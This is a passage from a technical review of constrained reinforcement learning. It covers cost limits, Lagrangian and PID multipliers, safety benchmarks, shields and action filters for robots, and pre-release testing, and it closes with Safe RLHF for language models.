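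The method still requires tuning β. In a version with learned critics, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of violation-free episodes on Car-Goal from 40 to 62 per cent but cut the return from those episodes from 5.9 to 2.3, although Wagner and colleagues describe the method as not overly sensitive to β. The main version has no critics, which made its updates about 30 times faster.

Even CPO, which gave up nearly all the reward, had violations in 7 to 23 per cent of episodes on the Push and Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients and to cost signals that appear only on contact with a hazard, and they recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

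### Choosing what to constrain

A limit on the average cost is enough for harms that add up. To check whether the tail needs its own constraint, the designer can run a trained policy for a thousand episodes and compare the mean cost with the mean of the worst 50. If the two are close, a CVaR constraint will slow training and add little benefit.

CVaR is the better choice when one very bad episode does more harm than many mild ones, provided that bad episodes occur often enough to learn from. The worst 5 per cent of a 20-episode batch is a single episode, so the designer should use larger batches or a distributional critic. For disasters much rarer than 5 per cent, the designer may have to make the simulator produce them more often and correct for this in the estimate.

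State augmentation suits an allowance for each trip, and it adds little enough overhead to try with an average limit too. Per-state multipliers suit a robot that starts in many places, some much more dangerous than others, but they require another network and a reliable cost critic.

A limit of zero is right for harms that nobody would accept in exchange for reward. SB-TRPO is a sensible way to train a policy to meet that limit, but on present evidence the policy will also need a shield. Testing it takes many episodes, because a policy that causes a disaster in 1 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 test episodes without one.

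## How much return safety costs on benchmarks

The slope of the return-cost frontier measures how much return a robot loses when a designer tightens the cost limit. Researchers can't calculate this frontier for a neural network, but they can estimate it by training many policies and plotting each one's return against its cost. Spoor and colleagues did this for eight Safety Gymnasium tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the point robot, and Velocity with the hopper, walker, HalfCheetah and ant.

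### Drawing the frontier

For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten policies per value for 35 million steps each, averaged the return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training, and drew a smoothed curve through the results. They also compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. The March 2026 version of the study reports 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs in total.

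Their program rescales the cost gradient, as Stooke and colleagues do, so that the reward and cost gradients have equal length at λ = 1. If the reward gradient has length 2 and the cost gradient has length 10, λ = 1 corresponds to an ordinary penalty weight of 0.2. Even after this rescaling, the best λ for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. On Goal, it rose from 2.31 to 4.67 when the limit fell from 25 to 10.

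The curves also differ in shape. Button's slope is roughly constant, while the hopper's curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and steep again above that.

The hopper's curve cannot be the true frontier, because its flat middle stretch dips below a straight line between two of its points. Either training failed to find better policies there or the smoothing distorted the curve. A measured frontier also depends on the algorithm. In a smaller test on Circle, soft actor-critic produced a differently shaped curve with a worse trade-off than PPO's.

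### From a limit of 25 to a limit of 10

The table shows what happened on the four navigation tasks when λ followed the ordinary gradient rule.

| Task | Return (cost), limit 25 | Return (cost), limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 41.8 (19.9) | 42.4 (9.6) |
| Goal | 22.8 (25.5) | 6.6 (9.1) |
| Button | 5.6 (26.7) | 0.5 (7.8) |
| Push | 4.4 (25.4) | 0.6 (8.9) |

On Goal, the tighter limit cut the return by 71 per cent, or about one point of return for each unit reduction in cost. On Circle, it had no measurable effect on return, as the small rise was well within the spread between runs. Spoor and colleagues' policies still earned a return of 43.4 on Circle at a cost of 3.9, so any steep part of the curve must start below that cost, rather than at about 20 as they describe.

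The task layouts probably explain the difference. On Circle, the robot can still earn most of the reward by driving a tighter loop that stays between the walls. On Goal, the hazards lie between the robot and its targets, so the robot has to take slow detours to avoid the last few.

On the four Velocity tasks, by contrast, the measured loss of return depends heavily on the method. With the gradient rule, HalfCheetah returned 2,746 at a limit of 25 and 2,940 at a limit of 400, which suggests that the stricter limit reduces return by only 7 per cent. With a fixed λ, it returned 2,862 at the stricter limit, and 4,089 at a cost of 284 when λ was chosen for the looser limit, which makes the reduction 30 per cent. The gradient rule understated the loss because it gained too little return from the looser limit. These figures are rough, since the return of 4,089 has a spread of 1,972 across the ten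 runs.

### Fixed, gradient and PID weights

Eight tasks with two cost limits each give 16 settings for comparing the three ways of choosing λ. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven settings, PID control in six and a fixed λ in two. In the remaining setting, Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by about half a unit.

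The ranking of the methods often changed with the limit. On Push, PID control was best at a limit of 25, but only the gradient rule met a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in the slope of the frontier. The methods' settings are another likely cause.

PID control's worst miss was on Goal with a limit of 10, where it returned 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. That return is over three times the gradient rule's, but the cost is nearly three times the limit. The controller probably adjusted λ too slowly. Its integral gain was 0.0001, and a run of 35 million steps has 1,750 updates. If the cost stayed 17.5 over the limit throughout, λ would rise by 17.5 × 1,750 × 0.0001 = 3.1, from 1 to 4.1, which is below the 4.67 needed to meet this limit. The proportional gain was also 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the values that worked for Stooke and colleagues. Spoor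 and colleagues acknowledge trying only one set of gains, so their results are weak evidence about PID control in general.

The fixed weights did not get a fair test either. The researchers chose each weight from a smoothed curve, and the resulting cost often missed its target. On Circle, the λ meant for a cost of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. For the ant at a limit of 25, the average return was −2,602 with a spread of 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly.

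### CRAX: the price on easier and harder tasks

CRAX, released in June 2026, has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and seven safe methods on all 24 combinations, with ten runs of 500 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. One of the seven subtracts the cost from the reward. Another, CRPO, takes a step to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost otherwise.

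The table compares PPO with the best safe result, meaning the highest return at an average cost below 25. Reach uses a robot arm, Lift uses a six-legged robot that must keep some feet off the floor, and Pathway uses a two-legged walker. Velocity and Height use a humanoid.

| Task | Level 1, PPO return (cost) | Level 1, best safe return | Level 3, PPO return (cost) | Level 3, best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
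| Goal | 36.6 (100) | 34.3, PPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 (193) | 56.0, P3O |
| Push | 64.5 (228) | 64.3, FOCOPS | 49.5 (461) | 40.8, FOCOPS |
| Circle | 127.0 (45) | 114.5, CRPO | 127.5 (99) | 57.7, FOCOPS |
| Reach | 205.9 (85) | 176.6, Sauté | 206.2 (106) | 125.4, FOCOPS |
| Lift | 16.8 (60) | 16.6, P3O | 15.6 (136) | 0.1, P3O |
| Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443, PPO-Lagrangian | 2,583 (607) | 903, PID |
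| Pathway | 8,262 (15) | 9,137, P3O | 11,025 (37) | 4,303, subtraction |
| Height | 5,230 (20) | 5,230, PPO | 3,868 (54) | 2,753, P3O |

At level 1, the safe policies' return was at most 14 per cent below PPO's on every task except Velocity, where it was 55 per cent below. At level 3, it was between 18 and 65 per cent below PPO's on six tasks. On Lift, where the robot has to keep four of its six feet off the floor, no safe policy achieved any meaningful return.

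Goal is the exception at level 3. The best safe policy's return was more than twice PPO's, so PPO must have trained badly. The same happened at level 2, where FOCOPS returned 73.3 within the limit and PPO returned 30.0 without it. PPO's return is therefore an unreliable upper bound, and the table may understate some losses because the true bound is higher.

No method dominated. P3O had the best safe return in 8 of the 24 combinations, FOCOPS in 6 and CRPO in 3. PPO-Lagrangian was the only method to meet the limit on every task at levels 2 and 3, but it did not have the best return on any of them. On level 2 of Goal, it returned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, so it gave up most of the available return and left most of the permitted cost unused.

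Plain subtraction met the limit on seven tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. It used a weight of 1 throughout, which was far too low for Push (a cost of 151 at level 1) and higher than necessary for Velocity (a cost of 1). Because the weight was untuned, the poor results on the harder levels are unsurprising, and a different weight for each task might have done much better.

The ranking also depended on PPO's clipping range, a setting with no direct connection to safety. In the main comparison on level 1 of Push, FOCOPS had a return of 64.3 and PPO-Lagrangian had 26.6. In shorter runs with three seeds, lowering the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81, with the cost still at the limit. P3O and PID control improved by similar amounts, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping. The apparent advantage of FOCOPS on this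 task may therefore come from a poor choice of clipping range for the other three methods.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost stayed close to each limit, and tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is expected if the frontier between return and cost flattens as cost rises.

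All these policies received measurements such as distances to hazards. The researchers also tested four of the methods with small camera images instead. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four, including PPO, learned a useful policy. On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less return with a camera on the robot than with the measurements, and even less with a camera outside it. Staying within the limit was also harder with images. A frontier measured with good sensors may therefore overstate what a robot that relies on a camera can achieve.

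### What a human player can do within the limit

Human scores help to separate the return lost to safety from the return lost to imperfect training. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) provides such scores for six tasks built on the video game Doom, averaged over ten episodes of human play per setting. The limit is 50 on the first three tasks in the table and 5 on the others. SDLA, the method of Yu and colleagues, had the highest return of the trained policies that met the limits.

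| Task at level 3 | Human return (cost) | SDLA return (cost) | PPO return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry weapons without overloading | 9.0 (31) | 2.9 (3) | 2.0 (118) |
| Collect items above lava | 35.3 (50) | 28.2 (44) | 42.2 (348) |
| Climb down a cave without hard falls | 104.6 (22) | 95.0 (37) | 487.2 (894) |
| Collect medicine and avoid poison | 36.9 (4.2) | 26.2 (4.5) | 53.2 (68) |
| Hit targets and spare bystanders | 16.4 (5.0) | 17.6 (3.5) | 34.9 (84) |
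| Blow up barrels and spare bystanders | 37.1 (4.1) | 20.8 (3.9) | 49.4 (24) |

On five of the six tasks, human play earned more than SDLA within the same cost limit, so the true frontier between return and cost must be higher than the trained policies reached. On the weapons task, the human score was more than four times PPO's. Overloading slows the player down, so ignoring the cost also lowers the return. At level 1 of the lava task, human play returned 57.1 at a cost of 46, while PPO returned 51.6 at a cost of 173.

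Difficulty recognising objects accounts for part of the gap. On level 2 of the weapons task, giving each type of object its own flat colour raised a PID policy's return by 21 per cent, with a similar safety cost. Exploration also matters. On the medicine task, a PID policy trained for 300 million steps at level 3 returned 6.7. When Tomilin and colleagues split the same number of steps across the three levels, easiest first, the policy returned 18.8 at level 3. Both policies met the safety limit, so most of the first policy's apparent loss of return to safety came from the difficulty of learning.

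### A safety gain with the wrong explanation

A new method that reduces the return lost to safety may do so for a reason its designers didn't intend. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined this possibility for their own method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to PPO-Lagrangian in driving simulators, hoping it would recognise a crash before it happened. The car earned a small bonus when the image matched descriptions of good driving, and the score raised λ when the image matched descriptions of danger.

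In the hardest setting of the MetaDrive simulator, with a limit of 25, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction, over ten runs per method, was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. The evidence suggests that the early warnings did not cause this reduction.

The danger score had almost no influence on λ. In the multiplier update, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the average score and multiplied the result by 0.01. On a racing task with a logged average of 0.624, this tightened the limit of 25 by 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001. When they recalculated λ without the danger score from the logs of 189 runs, it changed by at most 0.00036. The method also averages the score over a whole batch of driving, which discards the timing, so even a perfect crash detector could not have warned of a crash when used this way.

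CLIP did not detect crashes in advance either, at least on the racing task. Its danger scores were lower on average in the 40 steps before a collision than at other times.

The bonus for good driving is the main remaining difference, and some of the improvement came from cars that did very little. In the hardest setting, 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. Excluding those episodes raises the share with a cost above 100 from 19.4 to 27.2 per cent for the new method and from 31.6 to 33.3 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, which roughly halves the gap between them.

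The gain did not appear elsewhere either. In the easiest MetaDrive setting, the share of episodes with very high cost rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent, though each method had only three runs. On the racing task, the new method's share was 8.0 per cent, higher than the 2.5 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian with matching settings but lower than the 18.3 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian with different settings. None of the racing policies completed the first stage of the track, and each method's average cost closely tracked the distance its cars drove.

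### How to judge a claimed improvement

**Return earned at a cost above the limit should not count in a method's favour.** Returns should be compared at the same cost. At a limit of 25 on Goal, PID control earned 1.9 more than the gradient rule in the study by Spoor and colleagues, but its cost was 5.3 higher, so the higher return is no evidence of a better method. However, a strict pass mark hides how far a method exceeds the limit. On level 2 of CRAX, PID control failed on four tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and these failures count the same as PPO's cost of 1,245 on Velocity. Readers need the costs and their uncertainty as well as the pass rate.

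Testing several limits is useful because a method may outperform others at a limit of 25 but do worse than them at 10, as PID control did on Push. The pairs of limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend are a good starting point.

A fair test compares a new adaptive method with a fixed weight tuned for each task. If the best of ten fixed weights does as well, the new method saves tuning effort but does not improve the trade-off between return and safety. General settings, such as the clipping range and learning rate, need equal tuning for every method. If the new method has several parts, removing them one at a time while keeping everything else the same shows which part matters. The tests of SRO, for example, could not separate the effect of its penalty from that of a possible difference in the policies' inputs.

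**Reliable comparisons need enough seeds.** In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues repeated the level 1 experiments with 20 seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the average in either direction with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten, it was about 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but about 30 per cent on Push, Lift and Pathway. A narrow interval from three seeds can mislead. On Push and Reach, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, and the interval was wider with all 20.

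**Benchmark reports should include violations during training.** CRAX measures them as the average excess over the limit, divided by the limit. If the limit is 25 and the cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, the result is 0.2 × 50/25 = 0.4. Of the four methods measured, P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest excess on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its cost averaged more than twice the limit over training, although its final policy met the limit. Measures of recovery time, like those in the CSPO study, also show whether the excess came in one long spell or many short ones.

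Distance travelled, number of goals reached and the share of episodes with almost no activity help to distinguish a careful policy, which still does the task, from an idle one. The return should exclude any bonus that the method adds during training. On the racing task, one version of Tetteh and Fleming's method had a logged return of 31.8, but only 0.06 without the bonus.

### Checking a published table

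These standards can be applied to the main HASARD table from Yu and colleagues, in which SDLA came out best in all 18 settings.

Some of those wins are close to ties. At level 1 of the lava task, SDLA returned 44.5 at a cost of 29.5, and PID control returned 45.2 at a cost of 50.5. PID control is excluded because it exceeded the cost limit by 1 per cent. SDLA's policy may well be better, since it earned nearly the same return at a much lower cost. But the table covers only one limit per task, so it doesn't show how PID control would have done at a limit of 30.

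The only fixed-weight method is plain subtraction with a single weight. At level 1 of the cave task, it returned 237.7 at a cost of 0.7, while SDLA returned 243.3 at a cost of 43. SDLA ranks higher under the benchmark's rules, but many designers would prefer the fixed-weight policy. On levels 2 and 3 of the medicine task, the same weight was so large that the return was 0.01, and the table includes no smaller weight.

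The averages for SDLA come from five new runs, while those for most other methods come from three archived runs. The results are averages from the end of training, without a separate test of the final policies. Yu and colleagues plot cost over training for HASARD but don't calculate how often the policy exceeded the limit there. They calculate that only for robots on a different benchmark.

SDLA's largest wins are the most convincing. On the medicine task, it returned 38 per cent more than the best feasible rival at level 2 and 83 per cent more at level 3. On level 3 of the cave task, its lead was 76 per cent. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of seeds alone, but they could still come from how the rival methods were tuned. A good check would be to repeat the medicine task with a range of lighter fixed weights and ten new runs for every method.

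## Whether learned avoidance holds after deployment

Training with a penalty produces a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The deployed robot usually runs this network without the cost critic or the multiplier, so it has no component that predicts cost or reacts to it. If conditions change and the learned behaviour becomes unsafe, the robot keeps behaving the same way.

A robot that has learned to stop from 2 metres per second within one metre needs four metres on a floor with a quarter of the friction. If it still starts braking one metre from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 1.7 metres per second.

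New layouts cause a different kind of mistake. Safety Gymnasium rearranges the hazards in every episode but keeps their number the same. A robot that has learned to swerve round one hazard may swerve into another when the floor is more crowded than in training.

Errors in the cost critic can also go unnoticed during training. The critic learns from the states that the policy visits, and a cautious policy visits few dangerous ones late in training. The critic's predictions for unvisited states may be wrong, and so may the actions that the policy learned from those predictions. A shove or a wet patch can put the robot in one of these states.

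Varying the physics makes the problem harder even when the policy receives the true physical values as input. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with six existing safe methods, once with fixed physics and once with physics that changed every episode. For the point robot, the combined return over training fell from 25.9 to 16.5, and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

### SRO under unfamiliar physics

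Kwon and colleagues designed SRO to work alongside a shield, and they tested both under physical conditions outside the training range. In training, each episode multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, the factors came from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, with an equal chance of either range. The Goal, Button and Push tasks also had two extra hazards. (Circle kept its layout and used only the higher range for damping, because low damping made the simulator unstable.)

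Safety-Regularised Policy Optimisation tests RCPO with SRO, the shield or both added. Each version had three trained policies, and each policy was tested for 100 episodes. RCPO with both additions stayed closest to a high return at a low cost rate across the tasks. Adding only SRO or only the shield also worked well, but less consistently. CPO and Sauté kept costs low by giving up return, and the remaining methods' results varied widely. As in training, only the existing methods received the true physical values.

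Another test used the HalfCheetah robot with a speed limit of 2 instead of the usual 3. Fourteen properties varied, including the lengths of the robot's body segments, and the test again used values outside the training range. The combination achieved a better trade-off than RCPO did with the true values.

These results appear only as scatter plots, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The figures from the end of training are less favourable. Kwon and colleagues tested the combination on eight tasks with four different numbers of sampled actions, and its cost rate was higher than plain RCPO's in 13 of the 32 cases. On Point-Button with ten samples, it was 1.98 per cent, compared with 1.69 per cent for RCPO. Sampling more actions did not reliably help, which the researchers attribute to prediction errors and chance.

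### How the shield filters actions

At each time step, the shield works as follows.

1. Estimate the current physics. A function encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of a few pretrained networks. It fits the weights to the robot's recent movements, and the policy also receives these weights as input.
2. Check the distance to the nearest hazard. If it is above a preset value (0.275 in the experiments), carry out the policy's action without further checks.
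3. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state after each one.
4. Score each action by its predicted clearance from the hazard, minus a margin of 2Γ for prediction error.
5. Keep the actions with a positive score and choose at random among the safest few. If no action has a positive score, carry out the one with the highest score.

The number Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction. With 100 recorded errors and a target failure rate of 2 per cent, Γ is the 99th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts Γ as new errors come in. The margin is 2Γ because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard can each be wrong by Γ. If Γ is 0.03, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.10 scores 0.04 and passes, while one with a clearance of 0.05 scores −0.01 and fails.

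The shield applies no error margin in the first 100 steps of an episode because it is still collecting errors. This is also when it has the least information about the new physics. It usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so it may detect a collision too late for the robot to brake.

SRO with the shield takes moderately more computing time than RCPO. An episode of Car-Goal took 5.1 seconds, compared with 3.9 for RCPO, and the increase across the eight tasks ranged from 5 to 45 per cent. The extra time is concentrated in the steps that fail the distance check, which were 18 per cent of steps on Car-Goal. A robot with a fixed time for each decision has to allow for these slower steps.

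### What the bound leaves open

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run cost rate of a shielded policy is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the filter. When some action passes, the probability of a violation is at most δ. When none passes, the proof uses the worst-case probability of 1. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives δ(1 − ε̄) + ε̄, which equals the bound.

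With δ = 0.02, the bound is 2 per cent in the best case, where ε̄ = 0. That is only slightly stricter than the 2.5 per cent that the usual benchmark limit allows. If ε̄ = 1, the bound is 100 per cent. The theorem guarantees only that ε̄, like any share, is between 0 and 1.

The guarantee therefore depends on measuring ε̄, but Kwon and colleagues report only how often the distance check fails. That failure rate is a rough ceiling on ε̄, because the robot is safe whatever it does when the check passes. On Car-Goal, the ceiling is 18 per cent, so the bound could be anywhere from 2 to about 20 per cent.

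Unfamiliar physics can raise ε̄ without raising δ, because larger prediction errors increase Γ, which keeps the error rate near its target but lets fewer actions pass. A policy that takes the robot into places where every action is dangerous also raises ε̄.

### Gaps without a change of conditions

A policy's measured cost can change after training even if the task stays the same. Ramanujam and colleagues compared the last round of training with ten evaluation episodes for eight algorithms on their industrial planning tasks. They counted a gap as significant if the two averages differed by both more than 100 and more than 30 per cent.

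Ramanujam and colleagues found a significant gap in cost for at least one algorithm in six of the eight settings in their main results. P3O had a significant gap in four settings: inventory management, fuel blending and both versions of a maintenance task. FOCOPS had a gap in three of those four. They noted no such gap for CPO or for the Lagrangian version of TRPO.

Most of these tasks have no randomness, so bad luck in the evaluation episodes is unlikely to explain the gaps. The discussion of the gaps gives neither their direction nor their cause. One possible cause is that the program picks actions differently in training and testing, since many programs sample from the policy in training and take its most likely action in testing. A policy that is safe on average when it samples its actions may be unsafe when it always takes the most likely one.

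The threshold of 100 is four times the cost limit of 25. A policy whose cost rose from 20 in training to 110 in evaluation would not count as having a significant gap.

### Do filters make penalties unnecessary?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the strongest argument for relying on a filter to block dangerous actions. It defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can always avoid failure. A policy trained and deployed with this filter can achieve as much return in the long run as the best policy that never fails, so adding a penalty may seem only to reduce return.

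The proof relies on the filter leaving safe actions unchanged and replacing every unsafe action with a safe one. Every safe policy therefore remains available with the same return, and a filtered policy can do only what a safe policy could do. This means the best return with the filter is the same as the best return among safe policies without it, and an algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary task can also find it with the filter.

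The experiments used a car on the Goal and Circle tasks, with fixed walls and obstacles. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state, such as a standstill. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task. A second filter used a learned network to assess safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or ordinary soft actor-critic. Neither filter reduced the final return.

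The theorem's assumption that the physics and the filter never change is the one most in doubt after deployment. On a slippery floor, a filter that still uses the old braking distance would approve actions that lead to a collision. Kwon and colleagues' shield updates its model of the physics but looks only a step or two ahead. Simulating to a standstill with an updated model would address both problems but take more computing time.

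#### How a filter can hide mistakes from training

Even with a perfect filter, training may not find the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the highest safe speed is 1 and the best speed is 0.8. If the policy proposes 1.5 or 3, the filter changes either speed to 1, so both earn the same reward and an accurate critic gives them the same value. The policy then gets no signal to slow down, a problem Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

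The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each intervention,

w · (proposed action − safe action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposed speed of 1.5 and 4 for a proposed speed of 3, so the policy learns to move back towards the safe range. A penalty on actual cost would not help, because a filter that prevents all violations leaves no cost to penalise.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. With A2C, an algorithm whose policy picks actions at random, the penalty significantly improved the return on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved it on a building's energy system. It slightly lowered the return on a navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles. A large w could make the pendulum policy much worse.

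They also compared putting the filter in the environment with making it the last layer of the policy, where training computes gradients through it. The two versions have the same best return, and with A2C they produce identical updates. With TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, the version with the filter in the policy often failed to converge. Adding a penalty fixed this and raised its return to at least that of the version with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

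These results are compatible with the theorem on perfect filters, which is about the best possible policy and assumes the algorithm will find it.

#### When the filter will not be there

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, consider a robot that trains with a filter but has to work without one, because the detailed simulator behind the filter is too expensive to run in use. A policy that has always had a filter may never have learned to avoid danger. Their method, S-3PO, therefore gives it an "imaginary cost":

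danger after the proposed action − danger after the corrected action

Danger is a number that is positive in unsafe states. If the proposed action would have led to a danger of 0.10 and the corrected action leads to −0.05, the imaginary cost is 0.15. Training constrains the expected value of the largest imaginary cost in an episode to at most zero.

Sun and colleagues prove that a run with no imaginary cost would follow the same path and stay safe with the filter removed. The proof assumes that the physics is deterministic and the same in training and deployment. It therefore does not cover a robot on a slippery floor, where the policy's learned behaviour is inaccurate and there is no filter to correct it.

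#### The case for using both

Even with the shield running, the bound on its cost rate depends on the policy. With δ = 0.02, a policy that reaches states where no action passes the shield's check on 10 per cent of steps has a bound of 11.8 per cent. If training reduces that share to 1 per cent, the bound falls to 3.0 per cent. A penalty can reduce the share by training the policy to keep the robot away from such states.

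Penalties also handle harms that add up, such as motor wear, where a filter that blocked every instance would be too strict. The filter has to be the main safeguard against harms that must never happen.

Two safeguards offer less protection if they can fail together. In Kwon and colleagues' system, the policy and the shield depend on the same function encoder. If the encoder gets the friction wrong, the policy may drive too fast just when the shield underestimates the stopping distance. A simple distance sensor that cuts power to the motors would add a more independent check.

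### Evidence from physical robots

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators, and Kwon and colleagues list the lack of physical tests as a limitation of their work. According to Markgraf and colleagues, hardware experiments on quadrotors by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig in 2025 confirmed that a penalty proportional to the size of a filter's correction often works better than a constant penalty or none. This supports using a filter and a penalty together on a real machine.

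Constrained training has also worked on legged robots. In 2023, Yunho Kim and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea trained walking controllers in simulation using both rewards and constraints, then tested them on physical robots. They obtained capable controllers for several robots by tuning only one reward coefficient. The ability to walk therefore transferred from the simulator, but this is weaker evidence about rare constraint violations, which someone has to count over many hours of use.

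### Adjusting the multiplier after deployment

A robot could also keep adjusting its caution after deployment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that does this without changing the network's weights. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives the history of actions, rewards and costs on the current task, along with the remaining cost budget. It learns by imitating a teacher that searches for a hidden goal or speed limit and then uses what it finds.

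Their addition, A-Lag, puts a Lagrange multiplier into the finished policy. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the policy becomes

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

Suppose two actions are equally likely at first and have predicted costs of 0 and 1. The costlier one has a probability of 50 per cent at λ = 0, 27 per cent at λ = 1 and 12 per cent at λ = 2. After each episode, the multiplier changes by

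λ ← λ + η · (episode cost − budget) / largest budget

with λ kept between 0 and a maximum. If η is 2, the largest budget is 50 and the current budget is 20, an episode with a cost of 45 raises λ by 1. This is the ordinary Lagrangian update, applied between episodes of use instead of rounds of training.

The tests used unfamiliar tasks. Goals and hazards that had been near the centre in training were near the edges, and the walking robots had new speed limits. The table compares A-Lag with a separately trained policy of the same kind without a multiplier. A violation is an episode that exceeds its budget.

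| Task | Change in final return with A-Lag | Violation rate without A-Lag | Violation rate with A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5 to 7% lower | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 5 to 7% lower | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 6% higher | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 18% lower | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag's average cost was lower on all four tasks and in a grid world. But on HalfCheetah it went over budget more often, though by smaller amounts.

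The multiplier accounts for only part of the large improvement on Ant. With λ held at zero, the A-Lag network already had a violation rate of 21.0 per cent. The multiplier reduced it to 18.4 per cent but raised the average amount over budget from 1.56 to 2.23 per episode. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues point out that the network predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can favour an action with a low immediate cost that leads to higher costs later.

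Updating the multiplier λ lowered the violation rate on all five tasks compared with leaving it at zero. The method suits a robot that repeats a task where some early violations are acceptable, since λ starts at zero and rises only after an episode goes over budget. The robot must also be able to measure its own costs during deployment. For example, it won't become more careful about walls if it can't detect when it has scraped one.

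### Tests to run before release

1. Test the exact network and program that will run on the robot, with the same way of picking actions, under the training conditions. If the cost differs from its value at the end of training, find out why before going further.
2. Vary one physical property at a time until the policy exceeds its limit, then vary several together. Report low and high values separately, because an average over icy and sticky floors can hide a failure on the icy ones.
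3. Add hazards, move them to new places and start some episodes in danger. Include sensor faults and pushes that put the robot in states it rarely visited in training.
4. Run the policy with and without its filter, and compare it with a policy trained without the penalty. Record how often the filter intervenes, how often no action passes and how many violations occur before the filter has calibrated its margin.
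5. Time the filter on the robot's own computer and look at the slowest steps. Decide what the robot will do if the filter does not finish in time.
6. Run enough episodes for the claim. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes.
7. Repeat the main tests on the physical robot, starting at low speed with soft obstacles and an emergency stop. Set a violation rate and an intervention rate above which the operator will take the robot out of service, and keep measuring both after release.

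## Cost penalties in training language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that conversation with the token added. If the model works as an agent, an action can also be a tool call, such as running a program or sending an email. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) formulates this as a CMDP whose costs are harms, such as language that incites violence.

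Cost is harder to define for language models than in robotics, where a simulator can check whether a robot is inside a hazard. No formula can determine whether a paragraph is harmful, so researchers train a separate network, the cost model, on human judgements of harm. It usually scores the finished reply, so each reply has a single cost, assigned at the last token. Time spent in danger, the central quantity for a robot, has little meaning for a single reply.

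### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores the two separately and applies the Lagrangian method to those scores.

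1. Sample three to six replies to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask annotators to mark a reply as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then to rank pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. Fit a reward model R to the helpfulness rankings.
4. Fit a cost model C to the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
5. Train the language model with PPO-Lagrangian to maximise R − λC, with a limit on the average cost.
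6. Attack the new model with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming), and add the successful ones to the next round.

The loss for the cost model on each pair is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

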